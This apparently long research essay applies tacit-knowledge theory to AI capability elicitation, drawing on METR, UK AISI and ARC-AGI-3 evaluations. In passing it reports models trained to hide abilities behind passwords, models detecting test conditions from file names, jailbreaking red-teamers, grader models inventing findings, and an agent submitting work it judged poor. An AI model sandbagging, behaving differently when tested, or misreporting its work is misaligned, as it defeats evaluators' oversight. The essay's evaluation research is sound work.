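Economists came to the question because they wanted to treat knowledge as something firms can store and sell. In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, Cowan, David and Foray (2000) accepted that some knowledge may be impossible to articulate, but set it aside as not very interesting. They criticized other economists for treating anything unwritten as tacit without asking what it would cost to write down and who would benefit.

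Kimble, in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, explains their argument in terms of codebooks. A codebook is an agreed set of terms and rules that lets people understand a group's documents. If none exists, somebody has to work out the concepts and vocabulary before writing any instructions, which is especially expensive when the experts disagree. Somebody must then keep the codebook consistent as others add to it, which is hardest in a new field whose terms haven't settled. Once it exists, an extra copy costs almost nothing, so a codebook is most worthwhile when many people will use it for a long time.

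This may explain much of what the physicists and weapons designers left unwritten, though Cowan and colleagues weren't discussing them. Only a handful of groups were measuring the *Q* of sapphire, so a careful study of grease would have had few readers. The weapons designer who gave up on his textbook because the work was "too dynamic" was writing for perhaps seventy people. His remark could mean that the skill couldn't be described, but it fits at least as well with a textbook that went out of date faster than he could write it. The laser is harder to explain by the effort of writing, since readers of the detailed article in the *Review of Scientific Instruments* still began by telephoning its authors.

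Cowan and colleagues also thought that researchers often mistake well-learned rules for tacit knowledge. Members of a scientific group may know their codebook so well that they never open it. A visitor who sees nobody consult a manual concludes that they are working by feel, but they are following rules that they would look up if they had a dispute or forgot something. Cowan and colleagues thought that many of the studies that seemed to show how much tacit knowledge matters relied on an "overly casual observational test". Other groups have no codebook only because their members have never disagreed about what they are doing, so nobody has asked for one.

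Collins watched the laser builders and questioned them in technical detail. Still, part of what they needed was in print. Any physicist could look up how a wire's length affects its inductance, so the builder who put the capacitor on the bench probably knew this but didn't see that it applied.

Critics of the economists thought that writing a skill down changes it. Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002), in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, objected that Cowan and colleagues had blurred Ryle's distinction between knowledge about the world and skill. They added that people can rarely codify a whole body of knowledge without losing some of its original character, and that codifying it isn't always progress. Nightingale (2003), in *If Nelson and Winter are only half right about tacit knowledge*, rejected the division of knowledge into tacit and codified.

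Kimble's example of the loss is Xerox's first attempt to manage its employees' knowledge. The company recorded how it thought they ought to work and ignored what they had learned in practice, which later turned out to be vital. Kimble also reports Paul Duguid's objection, which closely resembles Ryle's regress. A reader needs a codebook to understand a document, but she also has to understand the codebook. Unless it is self-explanatory, she needs another one, and at some point she has to rely on something she learned in another way.

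The two sides never settled the matter. Balconi, Pozzali and Viale (2007), in *The “codification debate” revisited*, thought the debate had reached an impasse and proposed a more precise definition of tacit knowledge to restart it. Cowan and colleagues' practical advice still holds despite the criticism. Before deciding that a skill can't be written down, one should find out whether anyone has had a good reason to try.

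### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

Collins came to accept much of this. He told people that the first draft of *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) would take about four weeks, but it took two years. In a reply to reviewers, he admitted that all his earlier writings had failed to distinguish three kinds of tacit knowledge. The new division, which replaced his earlier five kinds, sorts tacit knowledge by what keeps it from becoming explicit.

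Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could tell one another but don't. It includes what Collins earlier called concealed knowledge and mismatched salience. He says that it is tacit "for no deep reason" and that people can easily make it explicit, at least a bit at a time.

Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain. A skilled typist, for example, slows down if she attends to the keys. Polanyi gave a rule for balancing a bicycle. A rider who starts to tip over by an angle *α* while travelling at speed *v* must steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to *v*²/*α*, so doubling the speed quadruples the radius needed for the same tilt. No rider can calculate this quickly enough to avoid falling, but Collins thinks a robot with faster reactions might. He therefore counts somatic tacit knowledge as something that people can, in principle, make explicit.

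*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a critique of the book, finds this reasoning odd, because a cyclist's own knowledge stays the same whatever engineers build. The engineers have described the task of balancing a bicycle, which is different from putting her knowledge into words. The objection matters a great deal for training a person, because the formula won't teach her to ride, but much less for keeping a bicycle upright. Packaging can preserve a somatic skill even when nobody could learn it from the description.

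Collective tacit knowledge is the kind that Collins thinks nobody can make explicit. Language is his most important case. *Personal or Collective Knowledge* (Taber, 2013), a review of the book, gives two of his other examples, walking through a crowd and driving in traffic. No written rules cover how close one may walk to a stranger, which depends on the country and the occasion and changes over time. Collins concludes that the knowledge belongs to the society, and that individuals can get it and keep it up to date only by taking part in that society's life.

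A single job can involve all three kinds. In his book, Collins analyses the work of a master baker, much of which a machine can take over. But somebody still has to judge how much a loaf can vary before it becomes unacceptable. Collins classes that judgement as collective, because the standard comes from the people who eat bread.

He added the words "as far as we can foresee" to the claim that nobody can make such knowledge explicit. He meant that people won't learn to do this by small steps from what they know now, though some genius might one day explain how societies work.

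Taber doubted that the obstacle was so deep. He argued that if people can detect the cues that guide their behaviour, somebody could in principle codify those cues and program them into a machine. Collins had written that nobody knew how to build a machine that could even mimic collective knowledge. Language models have since made that statement out of date, because they write fluently and usually recognise what suits the occasion. But their developers trained them on an enormous quantity of human writing instead of codifying the cues, and this training is nearer to Collins's idea of learning by immersion. Neither Taber nor Collins discussed language models, which are strong evidence against Collins on what machines can do but much weaker evidence that anyone can write the rules down.

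Taber also thought relational knowledge shouldn't be called "tacit". If one physicist knows something and hasn't told another, the first has explicit knowledge and the second is ignorant. This is partly a disagreement about terminology, but it affects how much the laser study proves. Collins now says much of what the laser builders lacked was relational knowledge. The best-known evidence for tacit knowledge therefore consists largely of things people could have told one another.

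He adds that relational knowledge feels just like the other kinds to someone who lacks it, because she still has to find a person who has it. The laser builders needed their visits and telephone calls in 1971, but that doesn't show that no manual could ever have replaced that contact.

### What a failed copy proves

When a competent team has the documents and still fails, tacit knowledge is only one possible explanation. The documents may lack ordinary facts, such as how reactor plutonium behaves. The equipment may be poor, or the team may give up too soon. Some people who say the documents weren't enough have something to gain from saying so, as weapons designers did when they defended testing.

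Successfully copying a technique doesn't always show that tacit knowledge was passed on. Early laser builders copied the short wire at the top of other people's lasers without knowing that its inductance mattered, and Collins used this as an example of tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* asks who is supposed to have had the knowledge, since apparently nobody knew anything about the wire's length. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits a similar example to Katherine Hawley. Susie smokes because she thinks it annoys Joe. Joe doesn't mind the smoke, but he can't stand the way she taps the packet, which she does without noticing. Susie is able to annoy Joe, yet nearly everyone on both sides of Ryle's dispute agrees that she doesn't know how to. Laboratories passed on the short wire by copying the layout of the apparatus, and a good photograph might have served as well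 as a visit.

Stephen Turner, an American social theorist, raised a more general difficulty in *The Social Theory of Practices* (1994). Nobody can observe the tacit knowledge that a group is supposed to share, only what its members do, and people can do the same thing for different reasons. Two cyclists may keep their balance by different habits that each learned from her own falls. If they shared one hidden piece of knowledge, it would have to have been copied from one to the other, and Turner saw no way to explain how that happens or to check that the copies match. He thought it simpler to say that each person forms her own habits from experience.

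Taber has similar doubts. He thinks people learn to ride a bicycle mainly from what their own bodies tell them as they fall and try again, and that advice from other riders only saves them some bruises. On this view, Checkhov's role in Glasgow was to arrange for the physicists to have the right experiences sooner than they would have alone, rather than to hand over a piece of knowledge.

Collins compares the social to gravity, which nobody can see or touch but which has evident consequences. The comparison makes sociology seem more precise than it is, because physicists can calculate what gravity will do. Still, some predictions do follow from claims about tacit knowledge. For example, a learner should get further with someone who has built a working laser than with someone who merely has all the details, and this was true in the few cases Collins found. Turner's objection doesn't refute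 such patterns, but it does make "they lacked the group's tacit knowledge" a poor explanation when the only evidence for it is the failure itself.

When success is harder to recognise than a laser's beam, the experimenters' regress makes it difficult to tell whether a copy has failed. In *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, Collins and Evans argue that scientists then have to judge which experimenters are competent, and that this judgement depends on collective tacit knowledge.

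A better study would compare people who have the same explicit knowledge but different amounts of practice. *Measuring Tacit Knowledge* (Klein, 2016) describes one by the economist David Chan, who matched pairs of trainee doctors with similar explicit knowledge but different levels of experience. The comparison isn't perfect, because experience may also bring other things, such as more authority over colleagues. But it rules out missing textbook knowledge as an explanation much more convincingly than anything in the history of lasers or bombs. An AI institute could run a version of it by giving new and experienced elicitors the same guide and budget.

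### Four questions to ask about a tacit skill

Most claims about tacit skill come without a controlled comparison. A reader can still learn a good deal by asking four questions.

1. Who says so? Experts whose jobs depend on a rare skill may exaggerate it, and outside testers who want more access to a model have a reason to say that written guidance isn't enough. Agreement from people with opposing interests is worth more. Experts can also understate a skill that they no longer notice, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's Soviet weapons scientist did at first.

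2. Did the learners have full written information? Failure with a thin article shows very little. The claim is much stronger if the authors were trying to tell everything, and the learners had suitable equipment, the right training and enough time.

3. Did contact help, and what did it supply? If one telephone call solved the problem, the knowledge was relational and belongs in the next edition of the manual. Weeks of practice beside an expert suggest something harder to write down, provided that the expert didn't also bring better materials, as Checkhov did with his silk thread.

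4. Did anyone succeed without contact? If so, contact wasn't necessary, but the learners may have had to work out the missing skill for themselves. The time they took then gives a rough idea of what contact would have been worth. If nobody succeeded, it matters how many people seriously tried.

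## Which parts of elicitation skill resist being written down?

NIST, the American standards agency, took comments until March 2026 on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". Much of what elicitors know may therefore be unwritten only because the field is young. One way to separate this knowledge from what is hard to write down at all is to follow one elicitation effort from start to finish and ask what a written instruction could settle at each step.

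Researchers at the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) spent two months standardising how its teams run elicitation experiments, and produced a checklist. Some items are ordinary scientific practice, such as setting a baseline, running a pilot study and reporting failed ideas so that colleagues don't repeat them. Others are what the institute calls craftsmanship, such as fixing egregious failures and trying every prompting technique that might help. It treats the more intuitive and creative parts as "evolving norms", and has set up a working group to coordinate the effort. The institute evidently thinks these parts aren't ready for a checklist, though they might be one day.

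### From the baseline to the budget

An elicitor starts with a baseline, the score the model gets before she tries to improve it. Written instructions can cover nearly all of this step. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks testers to record the model's version, its provider, the exact version of the test code and every setting, including temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Even at a temperature of zero the answers can vary, partly because of how the provider's computers group requests, so the Network recommends several attempts at each task. Without these records, the baseline is of little use to anyone else. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic articles report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation is a claim about "a testing configuration".

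Instructions help less with judging whether a baseline looks right. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by evaluators from the AI Security Institute, METR and elsewhere, describes testing models on a set of hacking challenges. The evaluators looked for faults in the test because the models had done unexpectedly badly. Someone who didn't know what to expect would have just reported the score. METR's 2024 guidelines asked testers to try their whole procedure on a familiar model first and check that the score was reasonable. METR meant to add a specific number later, so until then testers had to judge for themselves what was reasonable.

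Next the elicitor chooses prompts. A guide can list techniques, and software can try them out. The Network accepts prompts that a language model has improved automatically, provided the tester records each change, the reason for it and its effect. But the elicitor still has to decide whether a wrong answer means that the model can't do the task or that it misunderstood the prompt. Sean Goedecke, who blogs about software, argues that the most important skill in prompting is expertise in the subject of the prompt, and gives as an example a conversation between ChatGPT and the mathematician Terence Tao. If he is right, much of the skill of prompting a model about virology or network security is knowledge of those fields. People can learn a good deal of that from books and courses, but not from a guide to elicitation.

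Noticing that a model lacks a tool is harder than installing it, which is usually routine. Giving the model a command line, for example, takes one sentence of instructions. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects published findings on why agents fail. In some evaluations, errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failed tasks, and adding a missing tool frequently improved performance by over 10%.

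A finished scaffold is code, so the elicitor can hand it over complete, but the skill of designing one is harder to pass on. The Network's guide leaves scaffold design out of its scope and refers readers elsewhere, including to METR. For example, a long task produces more text than the model can take in at once, so the scaffold has to summarise the earlier work. METR's guidelines listed summaries so short that they left out something important, and summaries so long that the model ran out of room. They gave no rule for the right length, which probably depends on the task. A Glasgow physicist had similar difficulty judging how much grease to leave on a thread. The elicitor has an advantage over the physicist because she can have a computer try ten lengths overnight and count the tasks that the agent passes with each.

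A token budget is easy to write down but hard to justify. Kirgis and colleagues cite research in which hacking agents kept improving over a very wide range of token budgets, with each tenfold increase adding roughly the same amount to the score. Because there was no obvious level at which more tokens stopped helping, the elicitor has to choose a budget by considering how much an attacker would spend, or how much her employer will, which is a judgement about the world more than about the model. Small details also matter more under a tight budget, because an agent that wastes a few steps may hit the limit just before it finishes.

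### Thirty failed runs

After the first runs, the elicitor reads the transcripts, which record everything the model wrote, the tools it used and what those tools returned. In an invented example of where judgement enters, an agent attempts 50 tasks and passes 20, a score of 40%. The elicitor reads the 30 failed runs, sorts them by cause, makes two repairs and reruns the affected tasks.

| Cause of failure | Failed tasks | Repair | Tasks recovered |
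|---|---|---|---|
| Badly formatted tool calls | 12 | Add an example of a correct call to the prompt | 10 |
| Token limit | 8 | Double the limit | 5 |
| Wrong reasoning | 10 | None | 0 |

The agent now passes 35 of the 50 tasks, or 70%. The repairs needed no judgement, and a newcomer told to add the example and double the limit could reproduce the result without opening a transcript. But someone had to read the failed runs and decide what had gone wrong in each before anyone could write those instructions.

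Another tester could easily have made that decision differently. She might see eight runs hit the token limit, conclude that the model works too slowly, and treat this as a real limit, leaving those runs alone and reporting 60%. Or suppose that in four of the ten reasoning failures, a tool had cut a file off halfway and the model had reasoned from what was left. Those transcripts would end with the model confidently stating a wrong conclusion, so a tester would blame the model unless she read back far enough to find the truncated file. If fixing the tool recovered all four tasks, the score would be 78%. The first elicitor's 70% would then be an underestimate, but neither the figure nor the table would show it.

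Some checks on this work are easy to put in a manual. An agent that fails a task once may pass it the next time by luck. If the agent had a one in ten chance of passing each of the 20 tasks the elicitor reran, it would have passed about two of them without any repairs. She should therefore also rerun the same tasks without the repairs for comparison, and take her published score from tasks she had set aside.

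In its guidelines, METR tried to set rules for the sorting itself, including signs that a failure is spurious. An attentive person with no special expertise should be able to spot and correct a spurious failure. The failure should also recur, mostly in the same direction, as when a model keeps assuming that tasks are easier than they are. These rules are useful, and a newcomer could apply them to the twelve badly formatted tool calls.

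METR's guidelines left the harder cases to judgement. They defined a real failure as one with no obvious fix, but an experienced elicitor may recognise a problem she solved last month where a beginner sees a limit of the model. The two could then sort the same transcript differently while both following the rule. METR also warned that some faults only look like bugs. If a browsing tool fails to display part of one web page, a tester can add code to handle that page, but the fix may help with nothing else, so METR counted such a fault as a weakness of the agent. Deciding whether a fix is general enough also takes experience.

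METR's *Resources*, an overview published with the guidelines, accepted that misclassified failures could make the estimate too high or too low. Testers will overestimate the model if they treat a real limit as spurious, and underestimate it if they treat a fixable fault as real. METR hoped that a small team "experienced" at such evaluations could do this much elicitation within a month. It was therefore writing for people who already had much of the skill.

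### How well do people sort failures?

Kirgis and colleagues give a recent example of how much the sorting can matter. They examined 13 AI models on a test in which an agent handles customer service for an airline. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks things up in a database and has to follow the company's policy. The usual measure counts only the tasks that an agent would pass on all of several attempts, in this case five. The researchers first looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed, and for tasks on which the better models did worse than the weaker ones. They then had two language models judge from the transcripts whether each result deserved a pass, and checked every task by hand.

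They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the policy the agent had to follow. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and another eight had errors in the database or the grading. Leaving these tasks out raised the models' average score from 20.8% to 40.0%.

These figures imply that the models averaged only 1.6% on the faulty tasks, so almost all of the rise came from excluding them. If some of those tasks were difficult rather than faulty, the corrected score overstates the models' ability. The researchers also started with tasks that every model failed, which made them more likely to find faults that lower scores than faults that raise them. But they later discovered that another group had already found many of the same problems, which suggests that competent readers can sort failures in much the same way, at least on a test with written policies to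 compare against.

Dubois and colleagues show how a reader's impression can become a written procedure. They read some of the low-scoring runs in their hacking test and saw that models were refusing steps as too dangerous or giving up halfway. They then wrote a simple program to search for messages containing "dangerous", "not able" or "sorry". It found a few refusals but missed others, because different generations of models refused in different words, and some refused without using any obvious phrase.

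So Dubois and colleagues defined four cases, ranging from an agent that earnestly tries the task to one that persistently refuses, and including one that avoids the task without ever saying no. A language model then applied the definitions to whole transcripts, since an agent may refuse at first and comply later. A stranger could now use these definitions, but the team could write them only after somebody had read the transcripts that the search missed.

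They considered refusals objective enough for one researcher to label the examples used to check the program. For qualities such as harmfulness or tone, they recommend several human raters, because people often disagree. This suggests that instructions will work better for some kinds of failure than for others. People can usually agree on whether a tool call was badly formatted, but they may disagree about whether the model had a promising plan and ran out of time.

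The guide also lists which transcripts to read first, including runs that nearly hit a limit, successes that took suspiciously few steps, and failures on easy tasks by models that solved harder ones. Each item probably began as some evaluator's hunch, and now anyone can use it. But Dubois and colleagues warn that people are often tempted to rush or skip reading the data by hand. They also say their advice on designing automatic checks isn't universal, and they call for research to test some of it.

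### Revising, tuning and stopping

Revision means repeating this loop. A guide can specify what to record each time, but not which of several possible changes to try next. METR's guidelines told testers to work on the most important causes of failure and to repeat until they had dealt with all the major ones. Alternatively, testers could deal with the five biggest and stop if new kinds of failure kept appearing. Five is arbitrary, but a fixed number lets two teams follow the same rule instead of relying on open-ended judgement, though the rule will sometimes be wrong.

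If the developer allows it, the elicitor can also fine-tune the model. *The Elicitation Game* tested how much this adds, using models deliberately trained to hide an ability. Some revealed it only when given a password, and others were locked with circuit-breaking, which is harder to undo. On multiple-choice questions related to weapons of mass destruction, many techniques recovered the hidden ability, and combining them helped. On open-ended programming tasks, only ordinary fine-tuning and training the model to stop refusing requests worked on the circuit-broken models.

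The researchers recommend fine-tuning where possible, and training against refusals where the tester lacks good demonstrations. An engineer can write down how to run the training so that anyone can run it. But producing good demonstrations takes someone who can do the task well, and recognising poor ones takes similar expertise. The experiment was easier than real testing in one respect, because the researchers had hidden the abilities themselves and so knew what to look for.

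Finally, the elicitor has to decide when to stop. METR (2024) acknowledged that even after some effort, testers may not know whether different circumstances would bring out much stronger capabilities. In its guidelines, METR asked testers to declare that they knew of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. A team of beginners could honestly sign this because they would know of fewer ways. The declaration's value therefore depends on the signers' experience, which a reader has to judge separately.

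### What practitioners say about the craft

The best interviews with people who do similar work are in *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023). In the winter ChatGPT appeared, Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 red-teamers, people who try to make language models break their rules. They included security professionals, academics, an artist and someone who worked at a cannabis farm. Their aim was narrower than an elicitor's because they wanted to get around a model's restrictions, not measure its abilities. They also worked mainly through short conversations, without the long-running agents of 2026. But both jobs involve working out what to say to a model that hasn't yet done what you want.

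Many of them described the work as close to magic. One rejected the word "toolbox" because people know what a tool does, and preferred a "pile of powders and potions". Another said much of the skill was making "snap judgments" about which techniques would work. Most professionals and amateurs learned from examples others had posted online. Their problems had no clear stopping rule, so they stopped when the output seemed good enough.

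Inie and colleagues asked participants to share their screens and attack a model during the interview, partly to uncover tacit knowledge. They added this step after the first interview, when they realised that concrete examples made the conversation much more productive. Similarly, Collins's detailed technical questions got laser scientists to admit things that general questions had not.

These accounts show that the skill was mostly unwritten, but they are weaker evidence that it couldn't be written. The participant who spoke of snap judgments also gave the interviewers brief and quite explicit advice. He wrote to the model formally and without spelling mistakes, as a professor would write to a student. He imagined a diligent reader with a high-school education who wasn't allowed to ask questions. He then looked for problems in the result and rewrote the instructions to deal with each one.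 Cowan and colleagues suspected that researchers often mistake well-learned rules for tacit knowledge, and part of this man's intuition seems to have consisted of such rules.

Poor records explain some of the rest. Most participants had no organised way of keeping their prompts or the models' answers, and many thought they ought to have one. One described his system as "kind of a jumbled mess" of notes, documents and memory. Most of them worked in their own time, so an institute with a budget should keep better records. But in 2026 Dubois and colleagues still found that much of what evaluators know about reading transcripts was in blog posts and internal reports.

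People may also get little credit for writing such things up. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025), a defence of prompting as a research method, says that researchers commonly dismiss structured prompting as "a mere hack". Someone who discovers that a model does better when it restates the task first may not think this worth a paper and may tell only a colleague, so outside testers never hear about it.

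A better reason not to write down every trick is that it may not work on the next model. The AI Security Institute, which considers elicitation partly a craft, says that current methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly across models and tasks, which makes it difficult to accumulate insights. Red-teamers told Inie and colleagues that a prompt that worked one day might fail the next because developers kept updating the models. An accurate list of tricks for last year's model may therefore be nearly useless now. An elicitor's ability to find new tricks does carry over from one model to the next, but the old list teaches that ability only indirectly.

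### Collins's five kinds, applied to elicitation

No study appears to have applied the theory of tacit knowledge to testing AI capabilities. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) draws on Collins but is about preferences. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) draws on Polanyi and Collins to discuss AI-generated science. Sorting the steps of elicitation into Collins's five kinds is therefore an inference from his definitions and the accounts above.

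Concealed knowledge affects the baseline, the scaffold and the tuning most. A developer may keep its best scaffold and training data secret, and academics may leave the settings out of an article for lack of space. Kirgis and colleagues want developers to publish the transcripts of their own tests, but expect many to object, citing trade secrets and privacy. They suggest removing sensitive details and giving independent testers controlled access.

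Mismatched salience probably accounts for more of the difficulty in choosing prompts and tools. Suppose a developer has trained its model with one format for calling tools, which its staff use every day and never think to mention. An outside tester who brings her own scaffold sees clumsy tool calls but, much like the laser builder with his capacitor, doesn't know there is anything to ask. This case is invented, but Kirgis and colleagues report that developers' post-training can make models perform worse in publicly available scaffolds.

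Reading and sorting transcripts involves a good deal of ostensive knowledge. An experienced reader can point to the line where a run went wrong more easily than she can define what makes a line like that important. Dubois and colleagues suggest asking a language model to find the "critical juncture" at which an agent left the path to the solution. They also recommend that instructions for a model grading transcripts include both definitions and examples of what does and doesn't fit each category. Much the same advice would apply to training a person. A line of text can be copied into the manual exactly as the expert saw it, unlike the feel of a clamp.

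It is hard to find examples of unrecognized knowledge until somebody recognizes it. Dubois and colleagues mention one from a test of whether agents would carry out harmful requests. Error messages displayed file paths containing the word "benchmark", which revealed to the models that they were in a test, and researchers noticed only later. An elicitor whose folder names didn't include that word would have avoided the problem without knowing it. A colleague who copied her instructions but not her folder names might have got different results.

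Uncognizable knowledge includes the command of ordinary language that lets an elicitor write a clear request and notice an evasive answer, though she can't explain how she does either. A developer's staff and outside testers already share this ability, as the Moscow and Glasgow groups shared the language of physics, so they don't need to teach it to each other. This ability matters more when testers work in a second language, or when the test depends on what a particular community would find insulting or persuasive.

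It is harder to tell whether familiarity with one model, gained over months of use, can be written down. One of the red-teamers said he had a fair amount of intuition about what a model could and couldn't do. That intuition could be an ability he can't put into words, or a few hundred small facts he had never had a reason to list. The second seems more likely, because he readily stated rules when the interviewers asked. Nobody can be sure without trying to make such a list and seeing whether it helps a newcomer.

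On this classification, nearly all of the work can be put into words. Most of what outsiders lack is relational knowledge, Collins's later term for things people could tell one another but don't. The sorting and the decision to stop are the hardest parts to write down because they draw on several kinds of knowledge at once. An elicitor needs facts about the model, the ability to recognize what matters in a transcript, and a sense of how many fixes she hasn't thought of.

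### What software changes

A physicist who wanted to copy a laser had to build another one, and could get any new wire or electrode wrong. A scaffold can be copied exactly, including details its author never noticed, so the problem with the capacitor's position has no equivalent inside the code. In June 2026 UK AISI released parts of the research software behind its evaluations. Anyone who downloads it gets the institute's decisions about those parts, but not always the reasons for them.

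A scaffold's software can be copied exactly, but the copy can behave differently if a provider has changed the model or serves it at lower precision. A scaffold that suits one model may also hinder the next. When that happens, someone who only downloaded the scaffold has to work out the fault without having learned how the parts fit together, much like the owner of a DNA-copying machine that has given a strange result.

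Less of the skill has to be taught in person than with a laser, because transcripts record what an expert would point to. Checkhov's adjustments in Glasgow were lost unless somebody was watching or wrote them in the notebook. A tester can keep every word that passed between a model and its tools. A newcomer can then read the same failed run that an expert read, decide what went wrong, and compare her answer with the expert's notes. She could do this a hundred times in a few weeks without visiting anyone.

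But a transcript of what the model did doesn't show which runs the elicitor chose to open, what made her suspicious, or which repairs she considered and dropped. The Network asks testers to record the settings they tried and discarded, with their reasons, which would preserve some of this. Keeping such records depends on busy people writing down ideas that failed, and most of the red-teamers never managed to keep track even of the ideas that worked.

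The large number of transcripts also requires a new skill. UK AISI's *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025) mentions that the institute's tests generate thousands of them. No team can read them all closely, so someone has to choose which to read or have a language model search them. Dubois and colleagues describe how models used this way go wrong. Some began carrying out the hacking task in the transcript instead of grading it, and some claimed to have found things that weren't there. Asking the model to quote the relevant passage reduces these false claims. The tester also needs to recheck the setup whenever she changes the model that does the reading. She can therefore automate much of the skill of reading transcripts, but she still needs people who would notice if the automation stopped working.

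Recorded transcripts would also make it easy to compare newcomers with experienced elicitors on sorting failures alone. An institute could give both groups the same guide and the same failed runs, and ask which failures a repair would fix. It could then make the repairs and count how many predictions each group got right. If the experienced group did much better, the institute could add a hundred worked examples to the guide and see how much of the gap remained.

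## Do outside teams match what developers get out of a model?

A fair test would give a developer's staff and an outside team the same model, access, budget and deadline, then compare their scores. Most published comparisons were made for other purposes, such as checking a benchmark or advertising a product, so they don't separate skill from other factors. They still show how large the differences in scores can get and what tends to cause them.

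### OpenAI's training and METR's tools

In March 2024 METR measured how much OpenAI and METR's own staff had each improved GPT-4. OpenAI had turned it from a raw model, which only continues the text it receives, into one that follows instructions. METR's staff had then spent about a year building better scaffolds.

METR first tested the raw model and OpenAI's later versions on 195 tasks, using the same simple scaffold, which let them run commands and Python code. The tasks included repairing faulty servers, copying a simple web game and answering hard science questions using the internet. The raw model scored 5%, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 scored 30%.

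METR then kept the June version but added tools for browsing, editing files and handling images, and adjusted the prompts. In the most elaborate setup, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second copy of the model, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best one. The score rose from 30% to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Both scores had a margin of error of about six points either way.

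METR put OpenAI's gain at 26 percentage points and its own at 8, but the two teams worked under different conditions, so these figures don't measure their relative skill. OpenAI could train the model however it liked, while METR could fine-tune it only through OpenAI's service, which allowed one kind of training. METR also started where OpenAI had stopped, when the easiest improvements had probably been made. It spent only a day or two looking for prompts that suited the raw model, so its 5% score is probably too low and OpenAI's gain overstated. METR also wasn't working entirely as an outsider, since OpenAI gave it computing credits and technical support.

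The experiment is therefore better evidence about the value of access to training than about skill. METR tentatively concluded that once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent, it isn't easy to make the model dramatically more capable. It also warned that its tasks weren't chosen to test dangerous abilities. OpenAI may have done less to improve those abilities, in which case outsiders might find more easy gains.

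In METR's 2024 experiment, OpenAI's post-training improved performance about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4, and METR's own elicitation improved it much less. Later writers have overstated this result. *Frontier Lag*, for example, cites METR's work as showing that elicitation matters much more than the model version.

A side result is better evidence about skill. METR also ran the same model in two scaffolds based on other people's open-source work, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, and both did noticeably worse than its own simplest agent. The ReAct scaffold did very badly until METR added its own code for truncating long output and stopping commands that hung. All the agents used the same model, so access can't explain the difference. But METR had to adapt both scaffolds to its tests, and it naturally knew its own software best. It concluded that small differences in prompting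 or scaffolding can easily make a model perform worse by accident.

### The developers' scaffolds in an outsider's hands

METR said in 2024 that it expected AI labs to have significantly better agents than its own. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) checked this against products the labs had released. Claude Code and Codex are programming scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI, respectively, have optimised for their own models.

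METR's two usual scaffolds are more general, and METR hadn't tuned either for a particular company's models. One, called ReAct, is a simple loop in which the model takes an action, receives the result and then takes another action. In the other, Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several more propose actions, and others rate the proposals before the highest-rated one is carried out.

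METR measured the time horizon of each combination of model and scaffold. A time horizon of one hour means, roughly, that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 ran in ReAct and in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5 ran in Triframe and in Codex. METR then resampled its results many times to see how often each product would come out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so the two were about even. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so if anything the evidence favoured METR's scaffold, but the difference was not statistically significant.

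METR read the transcripts of tasks on which the products had done much worse than its own scaffolds, and corrected the scores where the scoring code had rejected correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. But the test may have put the products at a disadvantage in other ways. The software that connected them to METR's tests was still rough. METR also compared each product with the one of its two scaffolds that preliminary results suggested was better for the model, which was ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. And METR didn't use the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had made especially for Codex. It doubted that this version would more than double the time horizon, but even a doubling would be a large difference.

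The transcripts suggest that one reason the products didn't do better is that METR's tests had no human in them. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, though there was no user to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code worked through a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In other runs it had a limited number of chances to query a function, used most of them in an automatic script, and didn't print the answers. Programmers mostly use these products interactively and could have stepped in at any of these points.

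METR had seen no major improvement in earlier trials with other Anthropic and OpenAI models either. So an outside tester with a competent scaffold probably loses little by not using the developer's public one, at least on tasks like METR's. But developers may have better scaffolds that they don't release. METR also ran both sides of the comparison itself, so it tested the skill built into the developers' software but not whatever their engineers know about using it.

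### OpenAI reads the transcripts

A much bigger difference appeared in 2026 on a set of puzzle games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, introduced a benchmark in which the player gets no instructions and must work out each game's rules and goal by playing. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people, so a model that reaches a solution after many wasted actions scores lower than one that works the game out.

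ARC Prize runs every company's models in the same simple scaffold, which it calls its standard harness. With this harness, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The score puzzled OpenAI's staff, who knew the model had solved a longstanding problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes their investigation.

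They read records of the model's attempts, as ARC Prize had done with an earlier OpenAI model, and at first got the same impression. The model thought a long time before each move and made little progress. Then they noticed that the scaffold threw away the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work the game out again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also began deleting the oldest part, so the model lost its early moves as well.

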